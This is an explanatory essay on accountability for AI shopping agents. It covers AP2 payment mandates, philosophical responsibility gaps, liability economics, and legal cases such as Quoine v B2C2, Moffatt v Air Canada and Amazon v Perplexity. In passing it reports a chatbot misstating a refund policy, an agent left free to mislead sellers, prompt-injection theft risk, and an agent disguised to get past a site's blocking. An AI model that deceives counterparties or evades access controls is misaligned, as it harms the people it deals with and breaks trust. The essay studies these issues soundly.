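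AP2 uses a technique called selective disclosure. Suppose a mandate permits two shops. It contains a hash of each shop's details, and the agent shows the first shop only that shop's details. The shop recalculates the hash to confirm that it is on the list, but cannot read the other entry. Each hash also includes random data, called a salt. Without the salt, a shop could hash its rivals' names and look for a match. The wallet can add decoy hashes to hide how many shops are on the list.

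AP2 also hides the list of products from the payment companies and the spending limit from the shop. The two halves share a hash, so an investigator can match them in a dispute. The specification allows one company to play several roles, which weakens this separation. For example, a shop that processes its own payments may learn that the buyer was willing to pay up to $200.

Investigators can use selectively disclosed records only if someone has kept the readable details as well as the hashes. A company that deletes those details early protects its customers' privacy but may leave the customers without evidence.

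### Whom the records protect

One objection to these schemes is that they mainly protect companies. According to AP2's documentation, the shop receives the checkout mandate partly as evidence for disputes. The designers want mandates to be "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny them later. The specification lists the shop, the payment companies and the shopping agent as parties that may be able to supply the evidence, but not the user. A user would presumably have to get the records through the agent, whose provider may be on the other side of the dispute. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the evidence, how an investigator can retrieve it or how to resolve the dispute.

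The objection is strongest when the mandate is broad. Someone who has signed a mandate for any shirt under $30 will find it hard to contest an ugly one, whereas a bank might have given them the benefit of the doubt without the mandate. But the records help the customer in Luitel's case, because the customer should win if the shop needs a mandate to justify the charge and cannot produce one. It therefore matters a lot who loses when a record is missing. Counting missing records against the company that should have kept them would give companies a reason to keep good ones, while making the customer prove what happened would reward companies for keeping few.

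Luitel also proposes giving the customer a plain-language receipt stating, for example, that the agent searched three shops and tried to check out, but the shop blocked the purchase. This improvement would take little work. A user who has a copy of the approved limits and the latest log hash does not have to rely entirely on the provider's version of events.

### Adoption in late 2026

Most of the work on standards for AI agents is unfinished. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords. One FIDO group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how AI agents authenticate themselves. Another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments. Mastercard contributed a related design called Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log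 of the actions users have authorised, though this kind of cryptography usually makes tampering detectable rather than impossible.

Shops can choose whether to use AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a standard for shopping through AI agents. In its August 2026 version, *AP2 Mandates* describes the mandates as an extension that becomes active only when both the business and the agent's platform support it.

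EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, information that shops, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today.

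Several efforts to set standards overlap. Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing another open standard for how personal AI agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises shops not to wait for one. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). The WE BUILD consortium and FIDO see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a possible foundation for such standards (McConvey, *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, 2026).

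The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has completed standards for several of the general components, including OAuth, token exchange and the selective-disclosure format in AP2. A 2025 proposal to the IETF, *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would name the AI agent both in a service's request for the user's consent and in the resulting token. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

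The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper in February 2026 on how AI agents can prove their authority and connect it to a person. Luitel notes that its first phase covers agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. Consumer agents that deal with several companies may follow. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would direct NIST to work on standards for verifying delegation and require many agents to keep records, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

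FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, acknowledged in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody has settled how to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. The amounts at stake are small so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments it processed over the same period a year earlier.

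## Responsibility, accountability and liability

Even with complete records of a purchase, people can disagree about who is responsible for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Suppose an AI agent orders 200 pints of blueberries instead of two because of a fault in the code that converts quantities. A contractor's engineer wrote that code and falsely reported having tested it. The agent's provider had no reason to doubt the report. To attract customers who use AI agents, the shop had promised to refund any order they did not intend.

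| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| What caused the delivery? | The agent's order, and the faulty code behind it |
| Who is to blame? | The engineer |
| Who is answerable? | The provider, which owes the customer an explanation |
| Who is liable for the cost? | The shop, because of its promise |

A shop can be liable for its software's mistake even if the shop did nothing wrong, so the customer gets a refund without having to find the engineer responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other aspects of responsibility, such as the duty to answer for what happened.

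*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. For autonomous software, the provider is the actor, and the forum might be the customer or a regulator. An obligation to keep records is only part of accountability, because somebody must also be entitled to ask about them. The actor may be accountable even if it did not cause the harm, because it can afford to pay, can explain what happened or holds a senior position.

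### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. He starts with how people usually divide responsibility for a product. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility follows control. The argument then runs as follows:

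1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what they do.
3. Therefore, for some of what these machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer used a sound method and could not have foreseen this particular delay. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

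The language model in an AI agent usually stays fixed between updates, so it does not learn in quite the same way as the lift. But the agent's choices depend on web pages and messages that nobody at the provider has seen, so the second premise seems to apply to it too.

### Objections to the argument

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. Its main example is a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but is responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. On this view, people who use an AI system are responsible for the kinds of harm they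 could foresee, even if they could not predict the particular incident.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the lift's specific mistake. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less to an executive who wants compensation. The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

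The chapter is less convincing about who should answer for a machine's actions. It names the user as the most obvious candidate, arguing that users have a duty to know what their machines can do. That duty suits a military commander better than a shopper who uses an AI agent to buy groceries. The shopper cannot test the agent and may never learn how often it fails, whereas the provider can see failures across all its customers.

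The second premise treats unpredictable behaviour as uncontrolled behaviour. A shopper may not know which berries an AI agent will choose, but a $10 limit enforced outside the model controls how much it can spend. Matthias objects that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not guarantee that any particular lift will avoid a mistake. That seems right, but insurers routinely cover losses they can predict only on average. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and his argument is much stronger for blame than for the duty to pay.

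Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias describes only one of four gaps, and they question whether learning is the real source of the problem. Large bureaucracies also cause harm for which no individual is clearly to blame, and did so long before machine learning.

| Gap | What is missing | What it might mean for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
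| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Several reasonable decisions combine to produce a ruinous order |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A travel adviser cannot tell a client why the software chose a hotel |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions | A council's software refuses a benefit, and its private supplier will not say why |
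| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Developers think only about whether the agent finishes its tasks |

These gaps need different remedies. A compensation fund would help the victim of the ruinous order, but it would not give the person refused a benefit an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting new liability rules or more explainable software to solve everything. They propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to human reasons, and ensuring that the people in charge have the abilities their role requires.

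Other philosophers accept the gap but doubt that it is a serious problem. Simpson and Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society tolerates this if the risk to each person is as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while the standard for AI is still disputed. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Simpson and Müller and argues that some gaps are welcome.

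Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every precaution.

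In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car accelerates during a brief gap in the fog, skids and crashes. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks both people are still answerable for it, although how strongly each is obliged to answer may depend on how much they contributed.

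This is a good answer to the worry that nobody owes the victim an explanation, but it does little for a victim who needs money. Kiener separates answerability from strict liability, under which a party must pay even if it took due care. On his account, a blameless person can be answerable simply by explaining honestly what happened. Ten people could therefore owe the buyer of 200 pints an apology without any of them owing a refund. Nyholm and Lang suggest that those involved with opaque AI systems in health care voluntarily accept some responsibility for things they are not to blame for. The shop's promise in the blueberry case is a commercial version of this.

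### Four barriers to accountability

Victims may struggle to get anyone to answer for a harm, even when somebody is clearly at fault. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues have updated for machine learning.

- Many hands: an AI agent's purchase can involve the developer of the model, the company that built the agent, the makers of its tools, the shop and the user. Each can point to the others.
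- Bugs: people regard software errors as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for any particular one. If a program for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, as promised, its developer can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%.
- The computer as scapegoat: people stop looking for a human cause once they have blamed the machine. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
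- Ownership without liability: companies own and profit from their software, but their terms of service deny responsibility for the damage it does.

Signed records like those AP2 produces should help with the problem of many hands, because they can show at which step an order went wrong. They help little with the last barrier, because a provider may be able to prove exactly how its agent came to order 200 pints and still cite its terms to deny liability.

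The standard for calling a bug inevitable also changes. Cooper and colleagues point out that better tools can turn an excusable error into a careless one. Engineers now know a great deal about prompt injection, for example, so a provider that gives an AI agent unrestricted access to a bank account and an inbox would find it hard to argue that a resulting theft was unavoidable.

### Blame on the nearest person

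When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control, while the system keeps its good reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

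Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle to the oncoming air became extreme, and returned whenever a pilot began to correct that angle. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them on other aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

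In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

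The driver deserved some blame, since the whole job was to watch the road. Elish's point is about how much blame, and it does not apply to every accident. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became widely known.

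People who approve an AI agent's actions could easily become crumple zones, taking the blame for harm they had little control over. Most people in Anthropic's test of Claude Code approved a plainly dangerous command. In a real dispute, a provider could cite the user's approval as evidence that the user was responsible, even if hundreds of earlier requests had made careful reading unrealistic.

### Holding the software responsible

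Most authors reject the view that software is itself responsible for the choices it makes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that responsibility makes someone a suitable target for praise, anger or punishment, and that these have a point only if they can affect the target. Printing an apology does not mean that a program has suffered. Even the ability to suffer would not be enough, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase.

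The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day qualify. It describes a scientist who gradually replaces a person's cells with chips that do the same work, and raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to think that robots might one day feel pain, without claiming that they will.

Courts can make a company pay compensation even though, like software, it cannot feel punishment. A legislature could similarly require each AI agent to have a fund or an insurance policy that compensates people it harms. Somebody would still have to provide the money, and making the software liable might mainly cap what its owner can lose. Blaming the software also adds to Nissenbaum's third barrier, because it distracts people from asking who chose the model, granted the permissions and decided not to add a limit.

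### The cheapest preventer

A society can decide who pays for an accident without settling who is to blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost.

Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of making a mistaken payment of $10,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. The provider could prevent the mistake by spending $30 to add a check to its software, the shop by spending $90 to confirm large orders by phone, and the user by spending $120 worth of time reviewing every step. Any one of these precautions is enough. If all three parties take precautions, they spend $240, more than the expected loss.

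| Who bears the loss | What happens | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider spends $30 | $30 |
| Shop | The shop spends $90 | $90 |
| User | The user spends $120 | $120 |
| 10% provider, 40% shop, 50% user | Nobody takes precautions | $200 |

Making the provider bear the whole loss is the most efficient option. Putting it all on the shop or the user would also prevent the mistake, but at three or four times the cost. Splitting the loss fails because each party compares the cost of prevention with its own share. The provider would have to spend $30 to avoid an expected loss of $20, the shop $90 to avoid $80, and the user $120 to avoid $100. Dividing a loss can therefore leave every party partly liable but none with enough incentive to prevent it. In this case, the provider would need to bear at least 15% of the loss for the check to be worthwhile.

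If the parties could bargain easily, the initial assignment of liability would matter less. A user who bore the loss could pay the provider, say, $50 to add the check, and both would gain. But a single shopper can rarely negotiate with a software company, and may not know the check exists.

The result changes if the provider cannot pay for the full loss. A start-up with only $1,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 2% of $1,000, or $20. It will not spend $30 on the check to avoid this, and a victim would be left with $9,000 of the loss. The provider needs assets of at least $1,500 for liability to give it a reason to add the check. If it has less, putting the loss on the shop would be better, since $90 is still less than $200. A legislature could also require the provider to buy insurance. An insurer would have to charge about $200 without the check and very little with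 it, so the provider would add the check if the insurer could verify it.

A similar problem arises if the provider does not know the true risk. If it believes the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, it expects to lose $10 and does not add the check. It would do so only if it put the chance at 0.3% or more. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi proposed looking for the party best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison, which may not be the party with the cheapest precaution. The best-placed party could again be the shop. But liability also gives the provider a reason to investigate. If it could discover the true risk for $20, its total cost, including the check, would be $50, still below the shop's $90.

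The example leaves out precautions that work only in combination. A provider's check may be useless if the user shares a password, and a user who never bears any loss has less reason to be careful. A rule might therefore make users bear a small part of the loss, or all of it if they were reckless. The example's figures are also much more precise than real estimates, since nobody knows the chance of a costly mistake by a new AI agent to within a percentage point.

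### Does assigning responsibility change behaviour?

The cheapest-preventer rule assumes that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. Some relevant evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking. In a 1999 experiment, students who monitored simulated flight instruments with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events.

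Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) to test whether accountability would help. They told some participants that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part of it. People accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid, so what they had to justify evidently mattered. An employee who must justify only how quickly an AI agent finishes its work might have little reason to check that the work is right.

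The result did not fully hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots already know that they are responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. If feeling accountable is what makes people careful, making users responsible through terms of service they never read will not make them more careful. Wilkins notes that there is still surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation.

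Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for each spot they reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two earned them four extra cents. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the others delegated the reporting to a program in one of three ways.

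| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the program learned | About half |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

In the experiment, people cheated most when they could benefit without spelling out the lie. Telling an AI agent to get the best deal is similar, because it leaves the agent to decide whether to mislead the seller. A rule that held principals as responsible for vague goals as for explicit orders might reduce the temptation. The experiment did not test such a rule, because it varied how people gave instructions, not who would face the consequences.

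The effect also occurs with human go-betweens, but it is not inevitable. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who had to choose a human go-between to share out money picked those who would give least. But the paper itself reports the opposite result for artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In that game, people had to decide in advance how their agents would behave, and selfish choices could hurt everyone, including themselves.

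Payment cards provide a practical example of shifting liability. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on an American card and use the copy in a shop, and the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Chips are much harder to copy, but they help only if the bank puts one in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. From October 2015, the card networks put the loss from counterfeit cards on whichever side had not adopted the chip. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used it at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop's side paid. If both sides had upgraded, the issuing bank still paid.

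Visa reported that between September 2015 and March 2019 counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% across all American shops. The change in liability probably led shops to buy terminals sooner, because a shop that delayed now paid for the resulting fraud. But the figures don show how much of the fall came from that incentive and how much from the chips themselves, which banks were already issuing in large numbers, and there was no comparable group of shops under the old rule.

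Some of the fraud also moved to remote payments. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud, which includes online purchases, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online fraud was already growing, so the new rule did not cause the whole increase. But a chip does not protect a card number typed into a website, which is also how many AI agents pay.

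## Whose act it is in law

Before a court can decide who pays for an AI agent's order, it usually has to decide whose order it was. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states, gave a basic answer for ordinary software in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), published in 1999. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures and records.

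### Contracts made by software

UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the Act's official comments treat such a program as a tool of whoever uses it, much as DeMott does. The drafters thought programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left courts free to interpret the definition with that in mind.

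Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, as at an online checkout. A buyer therefore cannot escape a contract simply because software made it. Under section 9, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent.

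Treating an AI agent as a tool can be harsher on its user than agency law, which often lets a principal disown a deal that a human agent had no authority to make. Because a tool has no authority to exceed, a household whose AI agent orders 200 pints of blueberries instead of two has, on the face of it, ordered 200 pints.

Under Section 10, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program may cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the other party promptly, return the goods or follow reasonable instructions about them, and not have benefited from the goods. The parties cannot waive this right by agreement.

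| What goes wrong | Does section 10 let the shopper cancel? |
|---|---|
| The shopper types 200 instead of 2, and the site has no confirmation page | Yes, if the shopper acts promptly and has not eaten the berries |
| The shopper types 200 and clicks through a confirmation page | Probably not, because the page gave a chance to correct the order |
| The shopper's AI agent enters 200 | Probably not, because the error must be the individual's own |

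The shopper in the last row could argue that if the agent is only a tool, its error is the shopper's own, like a slip on a keyboard. That seems a fair reply to a shop that relies on the tool theory to enforce the order, but it would rarely help because most shops have a confirmation page and the agent would have clicked through it. The shopper would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less favourable to the shopper.

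The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, the Model Law attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

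A shop that has sold a household two pints a week for a year probably ought to notice an order for 200, but a shop with a new customer has less reason to, because the customer could be a caterer. The rule therefore protects principals only from errors that the seller has reason to notice. It also applies only between buyer and seller, so other law determines whether the buyer can recover anything from the agent's provider.

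### Trades at 250 times the market price

Software acted for both sides in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it using a program written mainly by its director, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems after a password change, and the program that posted prices on the exchange stopped working. With few offers left, Quoine's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it began buying ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

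B2C2's program offered the best price available. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether to use when it lacked market data, while the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoins, for about 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake. One side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, and a program does not know anything. Because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, four of the five judges looked instead at what Boonen had known or had in mind from when he wrote it until the trades happened. He had foreseen that market data might fail,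 but had not foreseen that customers would pay his fallback price only by mistake. The contracts stood, and Quoine owed damages for cancelling them.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that that trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Mance's approach resembles UNCITRAL's later rule and seems better suited to AI agents. Nobody programs the price at which a language model will sell, and the same request can produce different offers on different days. Judges who looked for knowledge in the programmer's mind would almost never find any, so the other side could profit from nearly every error. Judges could apply Mance's reasonable-trader test without evidence of what the programmer was thinking.

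### The airline's chatbot

Attribution was much simpler in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

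Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

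Other courts need not follow the tribunal, but its reasoning is easy to accept because Air Canada chose the chatbot and ran it on its own site to deal with its own customers. It is harder to decide whose act it is when one company supplies an AI agent, a customer directs it and the agent operates on another company's website.

### Amazon v Perplexity

In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser then carries out the instructions on Amazon's site, in the user's account.

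Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it did not want the Assistant in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. A browser usually sends each site a short identifying label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active AI agent, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a human shopper. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

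Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. For its CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

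Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the three Ninth Circuit judges who lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The court hears federal appeals from California and other western states.

Perplexity argued that accessing a computer means gaining entry to it, which no Perplexity machine had done. Amazon's pages went to the user's computer, and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. It also argued that any intent behind a purchase was the user's, because the software had none.

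Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than display pages. Perplexity had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper, and Perplexity's servers directed it. Amazon relied on a 2016 case about Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. Power caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook with its users' consent, and continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable. By Amazon's analogy, a customer's permission would not be enough once Amazon had refused.

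Smith found that neither side's precedents were a close match. The judges in the Power Ventures case assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it was allowed to. The browser extension in the case Perplexity cited passively copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users, whereas the Assistant navigates the site.

The judges started from the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. They took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that it was the user who had entered Amazon's computers with this tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this alone did not amount to entry.

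They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity break in. Smith doubted that Congress intended that.

The decision depends heavily on where the browser runs. OpenAI's Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers, which contacted each shop directly. A provider with that design could not argue that its machines never connected to Amazon's, even though the customer gives the same instructions and receives the same goods either way. The browser's location is a sensible test in a law about entering computers, but it would be a strange way to decide who bought something.

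Smith was careful to limit the ruling. He left several matters open:

- whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorised, which the judges did not need to decide
- whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence
- whether a provider with more control over its AI agent would itself gain entry to a site
- whether Amazon can enforce its own terms of service against its customers, a power the ruling does not affect

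The judges were also reviewing a temporary ban, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the amended complaint Amazon filed on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, and the statement concerned how the Assistant reaches Amazon's site, the ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

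Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

This wording has a drawback for users, because if the customer is the one who enters Amazon's site, the customer is also the one who breaks its rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation, welcomed the decision as a win for user control. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also approves of it, but in a comment there the law professor Eric Goldman worries about users' own legal exposure, since they could unintentionally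 break a site's terms if they do not check them before every visit. He also expects expensive disputes over how much a provider can do for its users before it becomes the legal actor itself.

### A right to send software

Amazon's customers may buy things by hand, so the dispute is partly about whether they may choose software to do it for them. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat this choice as a separate "delegation right", which they define as a user's authority to have an automated proxy use the user's existing account privileges. The user must be able to revoke this authority. The proxy must act as the user's representative without becoming a new owner of the account, and it may do nothing that the user could not do. The right would not cover evading security checks, ignoring limits on traffic or exposing other people's data.

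Zhang and Xu compare three ways to allocate control. If the platform can refuse any software, it can protect its systems, but it can also wait until others have invested and then demand a share, which economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose it costs $60,000 to adapt an AI agent to one shop, and the result is worth $100,000. Once the provider has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless the provider gives it half the value. The provider would be left with $50,000, less than it spent. If the provider expects this, it will not build the agent, and a net gain of $40,000 is lost.

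If users can send any software they like, the shop loses this threat, but the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as overloaded servers or leaked data. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform could not refuse an AI agent merely for being automated if the agent met checkable standards on authorisation, revocation, records and security, but it could refuse any other agent. In their simulations, this arrangement does better than either extreme, but they chose the inputs for illustration, so the results are weak evidence about Amazon in particular. Much would also depend on how well the certifiers did their work.

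The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would turn a similar compromise into law. Warner released a draft in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, when the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

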